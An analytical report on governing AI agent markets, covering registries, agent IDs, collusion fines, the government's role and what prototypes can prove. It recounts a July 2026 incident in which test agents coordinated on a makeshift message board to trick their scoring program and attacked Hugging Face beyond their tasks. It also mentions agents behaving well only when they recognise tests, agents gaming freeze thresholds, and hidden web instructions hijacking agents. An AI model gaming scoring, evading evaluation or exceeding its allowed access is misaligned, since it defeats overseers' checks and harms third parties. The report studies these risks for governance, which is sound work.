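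Whether test requests work depends on which requests the registry answers falsely. If it gave false answers to 1% of all requests at random, 300 tests would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. But if it gave false answers only about one lamp supplier, tests about other sellers would never catch them. That supplier would need to test its own entry from accounts the operator could not link to it.

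### Agents that never join

A registry can't remove an agent that never registered, but buyers can refuse to deal with it. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers and users may have a reason to adopt agents certified for good conduct if participants can choose to deal only with such agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026) gives the general condition that certification is worthwhile for a seller if the payoff from meeting the standard is at least as large as the best payoff without it.

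For a lamp seller, the condition can be written as

r × B ≥ C

where B is the seller's monthly profit if it can sell to everyone, r is the share of that profit that comes from buyers who refuse unregistered sellers, and C is the monthly cost of being registered. If B is $10,000 and C is $1,500, an honest seller gains by joining once r reaches 15%.

A dishonest seller has more to lose from being traceable. If registration would also end frauds worth $9,000 a month, C becomes $10,500, and the seller will stay unregistered even if every buyer refuses to deal with it. Buyers can still protect themselves by refusing. As honest sellers register, the remaining unregistered sellers become riskier on average, which gives other buyers a reason to refuse too.

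The first buyers to refuse unregistered sellers lose the most, because many honest sellers have not yet registered. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also identifies cases where market pressure does not work. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle did not choose to deal with the AI system. A buyer and a seller of illegal goods may both prefer anonymity. Even honest firms may avoid checking, because checks cost money, delay deals and turn away business. Refusal therefore works best when buyers can check cheaply, have other sellers to choose from and would bear the loss themselves, as in the hotel chain's lamp purchase.

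Registered agents can also end up outside the system. Reid and colleagues describe how an outsider may get an agent to continue an exchange through a channel the marketplace does not govern. The hotel chain can reduce this risk by limiting its own agent to approved services, but it cannot limit other firms' agents. Hugging Face had no such control over OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems in July 2026.

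### Limiting the damage

The usual reply to these objections is that safeguards should overlap. If each of three checks misses one fraud in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one fraud in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same language model performs every check, the three may miss the same frauds, and as many as one in ten could get through. Safeguards can also undermine one another. Idowu and colleagues note that restricting communication between agents could make it harder for agents to report collusion. They leave testing combinations of safeguards to future work.

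A firm can also set explicit limits on its exposure to unknown parties, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The hotel chain could order 200 lamps at a time, which would put $6,000 at risk instead of $60,000. It would also need a limit for all new sellers combined, because one seller might pose as ten. Smaller orders mean more deliveries and perhaps a higher price.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would limit the agent's computing power instead. The agent runs under a licence that caps its computing and expires unless people affected by the agent support a renewal. Supporters and objectors both contribute money, and the mechanism gives more weight to broad support than to wealth:

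support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for 36. No amount of support can raise the computing limit above a separately certified safety ceiling, and the company that runs the agent also posts a bond.

This makes capture by one rich participant harder, but it relies on identifying participants correctly. One person's gift of 20 units counts for 20, but could count for 100 if that person posed as five people. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents this. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms, and regard an agent's potential to manipulate the people who vote on it as the main unsolved problem. The proposal is a mathematical model, so it is not evidence of how real voters or agents would behave.

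Operators also need to decide in advance what happens when a component fails. If the registry goes offline, the marketplace could allow orders below $500 from sellers whose registration it had confirmed within the past day, hold larger orders, and keep existing payments in escrow. A seller removed just before the outage could then keep taking small orders for up to a day. Short-lived credentials would shorten that period but make outages more disruptive. If credentials expire every hour, a two-hour outage stops every agent.

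Evidence that such plans work is scarce. Laws and colleagues measured how much their defences slowed a registry, but did not show that auditors would catch a dishonest operator in commercial use. In the mining settlement, researchers interrupted the agents but left the central ledger running. A marketplace could test its plan during a trial by switching off its registry or replacing a supposedly stolen key. It could then count the legitimate orders it lost and measure how long revoked agents continued to trade.

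## Is it too early to build it?

Even infrastructure that can survive an outage or a dishonest operator wastes money if nobody needs it. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected their agents to other firms' agents deliberately, so a shared registry built today would govern dealings that are still uncommon. It may be too early for anyone to build this infrastructure, or only too early for governments to step in while companies build for themselves.

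### Reasons to wait

Nobody yet knows exactly what the infrastructure has to do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, argues that making rules for agents will require substantial research, and lists 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones. A system built before they are answered may solve the wrong problem. The operator of the lamp marketplace might spend a year building a registry of which model each sales agent runs on, then find that most disputes are about lamps listed with the wrong plug.

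Mistakes in an early standard can also last, because once thousands of firms have written software around it, they all have to change before anyone can drop it. Internet routing still has problems because its protocol, which dates from 1989, was designed without a check on whether networks' announcements were true. An agent ID standard could have similarly lasting flaws if its designers misjudge what agents will be like. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. A standard that required a person to approve each registration would suit only the long-lived ones.

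Early rules may favour large firms too. Suppose a certificate for a sales agent costs $20,000 a year. A supplier with 10,000 orders pays $2 per order, and one with 100 orders pays $200. If a large company also writes the standard, it can fit the requirements to what its own products already do.

Some of the burdens fall on people who never use an agent. Hadfield and colleagues support agent IDs but acknowledge that central registries could expose sensitive information and that people may have to keep proving they are not agents. They also warn that strict limits on agents' access to payment systems could push agents towards less regulated ones, such as cryptocurrencies. Reid and colleagues add that agents may attack or capture the infrastructure meant to verify them, so a registry built in haste gives attackers a new target.

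### What companies will build for themselves

A further reason for governments to wait is that companies may build most of the infrastructure anyway. Alan Chan makes this argument in detail in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* Chan works at GovAI, a research organisation, and is the lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The post is undated, but it mentions Google's protocol for interactions between agents, announced in April 2025, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among that year's outputs. Chan therefore wrote it between April and December 2025, at least six months before the Hugging Face attack.

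Chan asks who has a reason to pay for each type of infrastructure. Users prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to build limited and revocable permissions, previews of what an agent is about to do, undo functions and monitors. This incentive is imperfect, since a company might still set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo function for certain actions. Chan notes that it took regulation to make fraudulent card charges easier to dispute.

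Companies also gain from helping agents deal with websites and with each other. Online retailers want to keep out spam but let in agents that buy things, so they will pay for ways to tell the two apart. Developers want their agents to exchange messages, check reputations and make credible promises. Tools for all of this need common formats, which Chan expects internet standards bodies could provide by extending existing formats.

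The infrastructure Chan expects private actors to neglect is the kind that manages systemic risks, meaning failures that spread across many firms. Suppose twenty hotel chains use the same company's agent to manage their stocks. An attacker hides instructions on a supplier's website, and all twenty agents read and follow them. Two kinds of protection could help:

- Federated monitoring would combine anonymised data on agents' behaviour from different companies, so that someone could notice the same odd orders at all twenty chains.
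- Circuit breakers could then restrict all twenty agents until the attack was over.

Few customers choose an agent because it makes the whole economy safer, so companies have less reason to provide either. Chan thinks they might provide some to protect the industry's reputation, and points out that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for leading AI companies to share information. But competition discourages sharing. In finance, coordinated trading halts came only after the 1987 crash, and the US council that monitors financial stability came only after the 2008 crisis.

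Chan then asks whether privately built infrastructure would work well. He expects companies to include security features and improve them after incidents, as they did when they promoted encryption for websites. He is less sure that they will treat all agents equally or make their systems compatible. A platform could allow its own agents more requests per minute, or make it hard for sellers to leave by refusing to let them take their reputations elsewhere. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that either was happening.

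He concludes that only one gap clearly requires government involvement. If a supplier wants its agent to present an official ID, the government has to give others a way to check that it is genuine, for instance by publishing a cryptographic key. This is fairly cheap where digital IDs already exist. For everything else, including systemic risks, he recommends that governments monitor the situation. Consumer agencies could test new agents, cybersecurity agencies could help organisations look for vulnerabilities, and other agencies could record where firms use agents, especially in critical infrastructure.

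If private companies turn out to be failing to provide the infrastructure, governments could bring them together to write standards, regulate them, or set up institutions to provide it. Chan did not think significant intervention was warranted yet. He cited the lack of evidence and worried that governments might lack the technical skill, that lobbying could weaken what they built, and that people might avoid using it for fear of surveillance.

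Chan's doubts concern what governments should do, not whether to build the infrastructure. In his talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, he urges alignment researchers to build it because attempts to make agents themselves safe will have limits. He also lists weaknesses in his argument about governments. It assumes that companies respond to incentives fairly rationally, although large platforms may be slow to act. He leaves for future work the question of what evidence would justify more extensive intervention, so people who see the same events can still disagree about whether it is time to intervene further.

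So far, events fit his forecast fairly well. By late 2026, companies had deployed approval steps and communication protocols, while incident reporting and emergency stops across platforms lagged behind. This supports his view of what the market will supply, but the gap he identified remains open.

Chan was less confident about the market in his earlier work. In a passage on oversight tools quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, he and his colleagues wrote that it was "unclear if the market will provide them to a socially optimal degree".

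### Reasons to act now

The cost of changing a shared system grows with the number of firms that use it. If the lamp marketplace has 20 sellers and each must spend $500 to make its agent work with a new ID, the change costs $10,000. With 80 sellers, it costs $40,000. The history of internet routing supports waiting, but it also supports acting early, because protection was very hard to add once everyone had connected without it.

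Waiting doesn't keep the options open if others are setting the standards in the meantime. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) says standards for agents are taking shape now and warns that they may not suit governments in the Global South that fail to engage early. The same applies to small firms. If large companies shape the first standard in their own favour, a government that stayed out will have done nothing to prevent it.

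Some evidence also suggests that the infrastructure is already needed. Blycha and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that groups of agents were beginning to operate across organisational boundaries. They also wrote that technical protocols were maturing quickly but did not settle who is legally responsible for an agent. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in which the internet company Cloudflare said requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. That figure measures traffic, so it does not show how many of those agents were dealing with other agents, and most may have been reading ordinary web pages.

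People were calling for early action before these figures appeared. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) argued that governance was falling behind the commercial pressure to deploy, and called for registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting, modelled on the systems that track ships. An index of 67 agents, described in AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), gave their argument some support. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. The index's figures are now old, and a developer may test more than it discloses.

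The most durable reason to act is that some protections have no paying customer. Suppose a shared monitoring system would cost $1 million and prevent losses of $5,000 at each of 1,000 firms, or $5 million in total. No firm would pay for the system alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Sensible decisions by individual organisations can make such losses more likely. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a government that standardises on one model makes testing easier but exposes every department to any flaw in that model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem across industries, where critical functions depend on a few cloud and model providers. EU financial rules partly address this by treating outside technology suppliers as critical infrastructure, and the UK was due to bring major AI providers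 under a similar regime by the end of 2026. But regulators' tools for systemic financial risk focus on human failures, not on failures that emerge between agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account of the incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

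OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking ability and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a system they all used to install software, and turned it into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

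The agents were trying to trick the program that scored the test. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scoring worked. About 700 took part, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. They kept going because they believed the scoring program also checked how they had obtained the answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

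The incident is strong evidence that agents can form a multi-agent system that nobody designed. A firm that waits to consider interaction until it deliberately connects its agents may therefore be too late. METR judged that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

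The incident is weaker evidence for infrastructure between firms, because OpenAI ran all the agents and needed nobody else's agreement to isolate, monitor or stop them. The attack therefore supports the case for better containment within a firm, and confirms the argument in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that common control does not remove multi-agent risks. It reveals little about how agents with competing principals would behave in a market, because these agents shared an aim and OpenAI had told them to practise hacking.

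A registry might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whom to contact, but it would not have kept the agents out. Hadfield and colleagues use the incident to argue for agent IDs because investigators eventually traced these agents, whereas a malicious operator might conceal its involvement. That is a reasonable concern about future attacks, but such an operator would also be unlikely to register.

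The incident also shows a limit of Chan's argument. He expects companies to build good controls because users want them, but agents in an internal test have no users. OpenAI still had reason to protect its reputation and avoid legal liability, but these incentives were not enough to prevent the attack.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

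### When is waiting cheaper?

A simple calculation can show what the two sides disagree about. The lamp marketplace has 20 sellers, and its operator could introduce agent IDs now for $10,000. There is a 50% chance that the marketplace will grow to 80 sellers. If it does, the operator will no longer know them all and will need the IDs, and introducing them then would cost $40,000. Otherwise, nobody will need them. An early design may also be wrong, and then all 80 sellers would have to adapt to a new one, again for $40,000.

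Let q be the chance that the early design is wrong. In thousands of dollars, the expected costs are:

build now = 10 + 0.5 × q × 40 = 10 + 20q

wait = 0.5 × 40 = 20

The 0.5 appears in the first line because the operator has to replace a wrong design only if the marketplace grows. Waiting is cheaper when 10 + 20q is more than 20, which means q is above 0.5. If the chance of a wrong design is 40%, for example, building now costs $18,000 on average and waiting costs $20,000.

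This leaves out any harm during the delay. Suppose that growth without working IDs would also lead to $20,000 of fraud before the operator could introduce them, and that a wrong early design would not prevent it. Waiting then costs 0.5 × (40 + 20) = 30, and building now costs 10 + 30q, so waiting is cheaper only if q is more than two-thirds. The table shows how other changes to the original example, each made separately, affect the result.

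| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a wrong design is |
|---|---|
| None | Above 50% |
| The delay allows $20,000 of fraud | Above 67% |
| Replacing a wrong design costs $80,000 | Above 25% |
| Replacing a wrong design costs $15,000 | Never |
| The chance of growth is 20% | Always |

The numbers are invented, and the example favours waiting because it assumes that a later design would be right the first time. But it separates two reasons for delay. One is the belief that firms' agents will rarely deal with each other, which becomes less plausible if such dealings grow. The other is the fear of lock-in, which depends on how much it would cost to replace the design. Waiting improves a design only if the operator learns something in the meantime, and it would learn very little from a year in which no outside agents traded on the marketplace.

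### What can be undone later

If the difficulty of replacing a mistake matters this much, whether it is too early to build agent infrastructure depends on the component, because some components are much easier to reverse than others.

| Component | Cost of reversing it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits and approval steps | Low | A firm can change its own settings |
| Logs of agents' actions | Low | A firm can change the format or delete old records |
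| A software interface for agents on one site | Low to moderate | The operator can keep the old version running while members switch |
| A circuit breaker on one marketplace | Low to moderate | The operator can change the threshold, but a bad halt may already have cost members sales |
| An ID format that many industries share | High | Every firm that issues or checks IDs has to change its software |
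| A central registry of the people behind agents | High | Nobody can recall personal data once it leaks |
| Separate network channels for agents | High | Networks would have to be rebuilt a second time |
| Legal personhood for agents | High | Agents may already hold property, owe debts and have contracts |

An agent channel appears in two forms because they take different amounts of work to build. A marketplace can add a software interface in weeks, but Gilbert + Tobin expect that separating agents' traffic within communications networks would require large-scale re-engineering.

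Designers can make some expensive components easier to change. An ID can include a version number so that buyers' software can accept both old and new formats during a transition. Certificates can expire after a few months, which limits how long a bad rule stays in force. Hadfield and colleagues' voluntary scheme is even easier to abandon because firms can stop using it, but optional checks also weaken revocation.

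Companies could easily undo some of the protections that Chan expects them to neglect. Firms that pool anonymised incident data, for example, can stop if the results prove useless, although they cannot take back what they have already shared. A firm that starts late can reformat its existing logs, but no amount of later spending will recreate records it never kept.

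## What can a reference implementation establish, and what can it not?

Suppose a software company offers the operator of the lamp marketplace a reference implementation of a system that fines sellers for colluding. The software follows a published specification, and in a demonstration two simulated suppliers stopped dividing the market between them. This is useful evidence, but it does not establish whether a real supplier could evade the system or whether members would accept its fines.

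### Eight claims about a set of rules

Someone who presents a working prototype may be making any of the eight claims below, which are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The rules can be written precisely | A specification that different readers apply to the same cases with the same results |
| Software can run them | A working implementation that passes conformance tests |
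| Independent versions work together | Two teams build from the specification without sharing code, and their products complete transactions with each other |
| They change what happens in a test | A comparison between runs that differ only in the rules |
| They withstand adaptive opponents | Outsiders who gain if the system fails study it, attack it and keep changing their methods |
| They work in deployment | A measured fall in real harm, compared with similar markets or periods without the rules |
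| People adopt them | Firms start using the system, by choice or because somebody can require it, and keep using it |
| They are legitimate and worth their cost | The people they affect accept them and can appeal, and the benefits exceed all the costs, including those to outsiders |

A project can support a later claim without supporting an earlier one, so the operator needs separate evidence for each. For example, websites adopted TRUSTe's privacy certificates even though the certificates were poor evidence of good conduct.

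Even the claim that software can run the rules depends on the software's purpose. Kaptein and colleagues call Kyvvu's policy engine a reference implementation, but they present it as one way to implement their framework, not the definitive one. That makes it closer to a prototype by NIST's definition. If another company's engine blocked an order that Kyvvu's allowed, developers could not use Kyvvu's result to determine which engine was wrong.

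An AI system can also keep passing a fixed set of tests while the quality of its work declines. In a companion study that Aiersilan and Savitt describe, a simulated agent gradually cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions. It passed every pass-or-fail test throughout, but continuous measures of quality showed the decline.

To show that rules change what happens, a test has to change only the rules. Ruan and Zhang plan to do this for AgentCity by running the same economy in four versions. The first has no governance, the second adds rules in the agents' instructions, the third adds enforceable contracts, and the fourth adds economic incentives and simulated judges. Comparing each version with the one before it would show how much each layer contributes, although the last comparison would not separate the effect of the incentives from that of the judges.

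A firm can gather some evidence from deployment before it lets a system intervene. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a "flag-only" mode, in which the engine scores real actions and logs what it would have done. This would show the hotel chain how many legitimate orders the engine would have blocked, but not how the purchasing agent reacts to a block. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated.

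Measurement can only partly settle whether rules are legitimate. A system of fines might lower lamp prices for hotels while its audits drive small suppliers out of the market. An experiment can estimate both effects, but it cannot establish how much weight each deserves or who should decide.

### What one working example proves

A single success refutes the claim that something is impossible, because that claim covers every possible attempt. Mathematicians call this an existence proof when they show that a kind of object exists by producing one. The Cournot experiment showed that an outside system can reduce collusion between language models without changing the models themselves, at least for collusion as the researchers measured it.

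Showing that the rules made a difference required comparing regimes across the whole experiment. Even without rules, 10 of the 90 runs showed only mild signs of collusion, so one well-behaved pair of firms would prove very little.

The reference implementation succeeded with two firms and a system that had access to everything they produced, so it refutes only claims that apply to those conditions. It does not show whether the approach would work in markets with thousands of agents.

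A reference implementation that fails proves less than one that succeeds, because another design may do better. In Rehm's fishery, self-government almost never saved groups facing fatal scarcity, but it saved them more often when the models reasoned for longer. Showing that no design can work requires an argument that covers every design, such as a mathematical proof.

A success or a failure doesn't show how often such systems work, partly because researchers choose which designs to test fully. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues first screened a small set of candidate rules and dropped those that didn't reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the chosen rules and collected fresh runs for their main results. This is good practice because it keeps lucky screening runs out of those results. But the results still describe a design that had already done well in this game, not a typical one.

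### Working code in internet standards

Internet engineers have long wanted more than one working implementation. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 1996 rules describe an Internet Standard as a specification backed by several independent implementations that work together and by substantial experience running them.

Independence matters because a single team may not notice that its specification is ambiguous. Suppose one company writes both the buying and the selling software for the lamp market. Its engineers all take "deadline" to mean the arrival date, and every test succeeds. A second company, working only from the written specification, might take it to mean the dispatch date. The first joint test would expose the problem if it checked the delivery and not just the message format. If the second company had copied the first one's code, both products would use the arrival date and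 the test would miss the ambiguity.

The IETF originally had three levels of standard. To reach the middle one, a specification needed a report showing that at least two implementations from different code bases worked together. Dusseault and Sparks (2009), in *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard*, noted that these reports had varied widely in form and detail. Most specifications never got that far. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, merged the top two levels and dropped the formal report, on the grounds that deployment and use are enough to show that products work together. A specification now has to meet four criteria to become an Internet Standard:

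- At least two independent implementations work together, with widespread deployment and successful operation.
- The specification has no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones.
- It has no unused features that make it much harder to implement.
- If it requires patented technology, at least two implementers have separately obtained licences.

The patent rule could affect agent infrastructure, since Spera's company has a provisional patent on its method for finding dangerous combinations of capabilities.

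The entry level, called Proposed Standard, usually requires no implementation, although the IETF's steering group may ask for one if a specification affects the core of the internet. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft rewrite of the rules, keeps both levels. A later version was in its working group's last round of comments in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page. An agent ID format described as "an IETF standard" may therefore be one that nobody has yet implemented in software. Readers can sometimes check, because *Improving Awareness of Running Code* (Sheffer and Farrel, 2016) encourages, but does not require, authors to list known implementations in their drafts.

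Even the higher level leaves a lot untested, because none of the four criteria requires a trial against attackers. Engineers discuss security when they write and review a standard, but a protocol can have many compatible implementations and still accept false information. For example, the routing protocol BGP already worked between thousands of networks when a false announcement from Pakistan cut off YouTube.

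The process also does not measure benefit. An Internet Standard needs "a generally held belief" that it provides significant benefit to the internet community. Wide use is some evidence of benefit, because network operators can abandon a protocol that does not serve them. It is weaker evidence when the harm falls on others. Two suppliers might choose a message format that makes tacit collusion easier, leaving the hotel chain to pay higher prices.

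### What the numbers allow

Five of the 90 runs under the public graph (5.6%) ended in severe collusion. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit this result reasonably well, is about 2% to 12%. Without rules, the rate was 50%, with an interval of about 40% to 60%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the operator cannot tell from the experiment whether to expect severe collusion in one market in 50 or one in eight.

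These intervals assume that the runs are independent, as if each were a separate coin toss. The 90 runs came from six configurations, and the 15 runs in each used the same models and instructions. If runs from the same configuration tend to turn out alike, they contain less information than 90 independent runs. A common approximation for the number of independent runs they are worth is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

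where n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each configuration, and ρ measures how similar those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 90 runs are worth 90 / (1 + 14 × 0.1), or about 38. The interval for severe collusion then widens to roughly 1% to 18%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise the problem and also analyse the results by configuration, finding that collusion fell in all six. If the graph made no difference, each configuration would be as likely to get worse as to improve, and the chance that all six would move in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. When they treat every run as independent, the chance is less than one in a hundred trillion. Both results suggest that the graph reduces collusion, but the first is a much better guide to how sure an operator should be that it would do so with other models.

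Even six may overstate the number of independent units, because the configurations combined only three models. With three units, the best possible result would have a 25% chance of arising by luck (2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25).

A small experiment can also miss a real effect. In a companion study to SWARM, researchers gave Claude 3.5 models hostile instructions in 54 simulated episodes, and none of 19 statistical comparisons showed a significant change in behaviour. Aiersilan and Savitt describe this as evidence that the models' safety training was robust, but acknowledge that their small samples limited what the tests could detect. AgentCity's main experiment may have a similar problem, because with ten runs per version it should reliably detect only differences of at least 1.5 standard deviations. The Cournot graph's effect on the average collusion grade was 1.28 standard deviations, which is large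 by the usual conventions but below that level.

#### A clean record

A test with no failures can be especially misleading. Suppose the marketplace tests its order checks in 300 independent trials and no invalid order gets through. If the true failure rate were 1%, this result would still occur about 5% of the time. The operator therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million interactions.

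As a rule of thumb, the highest rate that fits a clean record is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that still fits | Failures this allows in a million interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The rule works only if the trials are independent and test the relevant check. Marsden and colleagues report that their ledger refused all 5,455 attempts to act on a false report about ore. If the attempts were independent, the failure rate would probably be below 1 in 1,800. But they all came from the same false report, repeated across six runs. The result is therefore strong evidence that the ledger handles that report correctly, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse to act on other false reports.

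The ledger's check for false claims of completed work was never tested in practice, because agents never made such a claim. Marsden and colleagues call a guarantee like this "held" and reserve "load-tested" for those that agents' behavior actually tested.

A failure rate measured in a test also holds only if future inputs resemble the test inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. If one type of order in a million gets past the checks, ordinary buyers will hardly ever submit it, but a fraudster who discovers it can submit only orders of that type.

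### Why "it works there" does not mean "it will work here"

External validity is the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another. *Evidence-Based Policy* (Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, 2012) argues that a good trial shows that a policy worked in the trial setting. Predicting that it will work elsewhere requires two further premises. The policy must be able to play the same causal role there, and the new setting must have the necessary "support factors", meaning the other conditions that helped the policy succeed.

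Cartwright and Hardie illustrate the first premise with a nutrition programme in Bangladesh, modelled on a successful one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Both programmes taught mothers how to feed their children better. But in many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided how to share out the food, so the mothers could not act on the advice.

California's class-size reduction illustrates the second. A trial in Tennessee had found that pupils learned more in smaller classes, and in 1996 California began reducing class sizes across the state. It quickly needed many more teachers and classrooms. It hired many teachers without full qualifications, and the results were disappointing. Smaller classes may still help, but they need good teachers and enough space.

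Fines could fail in the lamp market for similar reasons. In the Cournot experiment, the same model received the notice of a fine and chose the firm's output. In the lamp market, the notice might go to the supplier's accounts department while its sales agent keeps charging the same prices. The experiment also provided several support factors that the operator would have to find or create.

| Condition in the experiment | What the operator would need to find out |
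|---|---|
| The detector saw everything the firms produced | Do the suppliers also sell lamps elsewhere? |
| The researchers knew the firms' costs and could calculate competitive output | Does anybody outside the suppliers know what a lamp costs to make? |
| Penalties began after about five rounds on average | How many sales happen before the operator can prove a case? |
| A suspended firm could not return under another name | Does the registry link every agent to a verified company? |

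Adding one missing condition to a simulation can reverse its result. In the mining settlement, a tribunal could use the inhabitants' beliefs as evidence of sabotage. When nobody saw the sabotage, access to these beliefs never improved the verdicts, and removing that access eliminated the last few false accusations. When Marsden and colleagues added a truthful eyewitness, the beliefs improved the verdicts in 9 of 11 versions of the simulation, with no additional false accusations. Someone who had seen only the earlier tests might have banned testimony altogether.

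#### How experiments differ from the lamp market

Stakes in a simulation are usually numbers in a prompt. A simulated supplier that loses $700 to a fine has no owner who calls a lawyer or tells the agent to find a loophole. In a real deployment, people could make the rules work better or worse than they did in the experiment, for example by fixing a faulty agent or helping it evade detection. Anthropic's Project Deal used real belongings, but the sums were small.

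Most experiments also use few models. The mining settlement's language-model runs used only one. Marsden and colleagues stopped a pilot with a different model because it changed the pace of the agents' decisions about sixfold, and they regard that pace as part of what they were testing. A marketplace does not control pace this way, because its members may use dozens of models that work at different speeds.

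Designers often write the attacks on their own systems, and they tend to think of ones they already know how to detect. In AgentCity's planned experiment, five agents will form a secret voting bloc by submitting identical rankings of the proposals. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is the easiest kind of bloc to detect, and they leave partial or occasional coordination to a later paper. SWARM includes agents that deliberately stay just below the level at which the system would freeze them. Average toxicity in that scenario was 0.353, compared with 0.300 in the baseline, and no run met all the researchers' success criteria. These agents followed a fixed script, whereas a real opponent could learn from each attempt and do more damage.

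An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research showing that models can behave differently when they infer this. Suppose a sales agent would misdescribe its lamps in 10% of real deals, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It would misdescribe the lamps in only 1% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind would make this underestimate more precise without correcting it. Tests can also overstate misconduct. A model that recognises a textbook market may treat collusion as a harmless move in a game and collude more than it would with real customers.

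Finally, the Cournot experiment used models from 2025, and a marketplace that opens today would mostly have newer ones. A newer model might understand the fines better and stop colluding, or it might learn the detector's thresholds and stay just inside them. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever many members switched models.

Results from a ledger that rejects invalid actions should hold up better under a change of model than results from fines. A fine works only if the agent or its owner responds to it, so its effect depends on who receives it. The ledger works however the agent responds. The mining settlement supports this distinction, since its guarantees held when the researchers replaced conventional programs with a language model. The ledger's advantage lasts only as long as agents have no other way to get the same result, such as arranging a sale by email.

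### Where the prototypes stand

The table places the main systems described so far by the most demanding claim for which they have direct support.

| System | Most demanding claim with support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AULA | The rules can be written precisely, in part | A full formal specification and the results of its simulations |
| AgentCity | The rules can be written precisely | Results from its main experiments |
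| Kyvvu's policy engine | Software can run them | Published tests of its effects |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Software can run them | Evidence that its checks reduce harm |
| Defences for the SAGA registry | Software can run them | Evidence that auditors would catch a dishonest operator |
| Self-governing fishery | Software can run them | A clear effect of self-government on survival |
| MASFIT | Software can run them, including in live fish auctions | A measured effect on misconduct |
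| SWARM | They change what happens in a test, mostly with scripted agents | Agents that adapt to the rules |
| Agent-C | They change what happens in a test | Opponents that look for gaps in the rules |
| Mining settlement | They change what happens in a test | Agents that try to defeat the ledger |
| Cournot graph | They change what happens in a test | More firms, and agents that try to collude unnoticed |
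| Tracing protocol | They change what happens in a test, with some resistance to evasion | Attackers from outside the research team and vendors that agree to take part |

Each of these systems comes from a single team, so none yet provides evidence that independently built versions work together. NIST's planned demonstration project could provide such evidence for agent identity, because it would combine products from different vendors. Certificate logs for websites are much more established. They have exposed misconduct by a large certificate authority, and the major browsers now require them.

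The most obvious next step for systems that have already changed agents' behaviour in a test is a trial against adaptive opponents, which can take place before deployment. For example, the Cournot graph's detector could be published and outside researchers paid for every agent that keeps prices high without being fined.

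## Which policy decisions can prototype evidence support?

How much evidence a policy decision needs depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. A government can give a research team $300,000 without first seeing a trial against determined attackers, but it should want much more than a promising demonstration before it orders every online marketplace to register its agents.

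### Six decisions and the evidence for each

| Decision | Weakest evidence that would justify it | Cost of an error | How easily it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | An important open question and a method that could answer it | The grant, and the time of scarce specialists | Easily: the grant ends |
| Run a limited trial | A working prototype, a plausible reason to expect a benefit and a cap on losses | The trial's budget and the capped losses | Easily, if participants can return to the old process |
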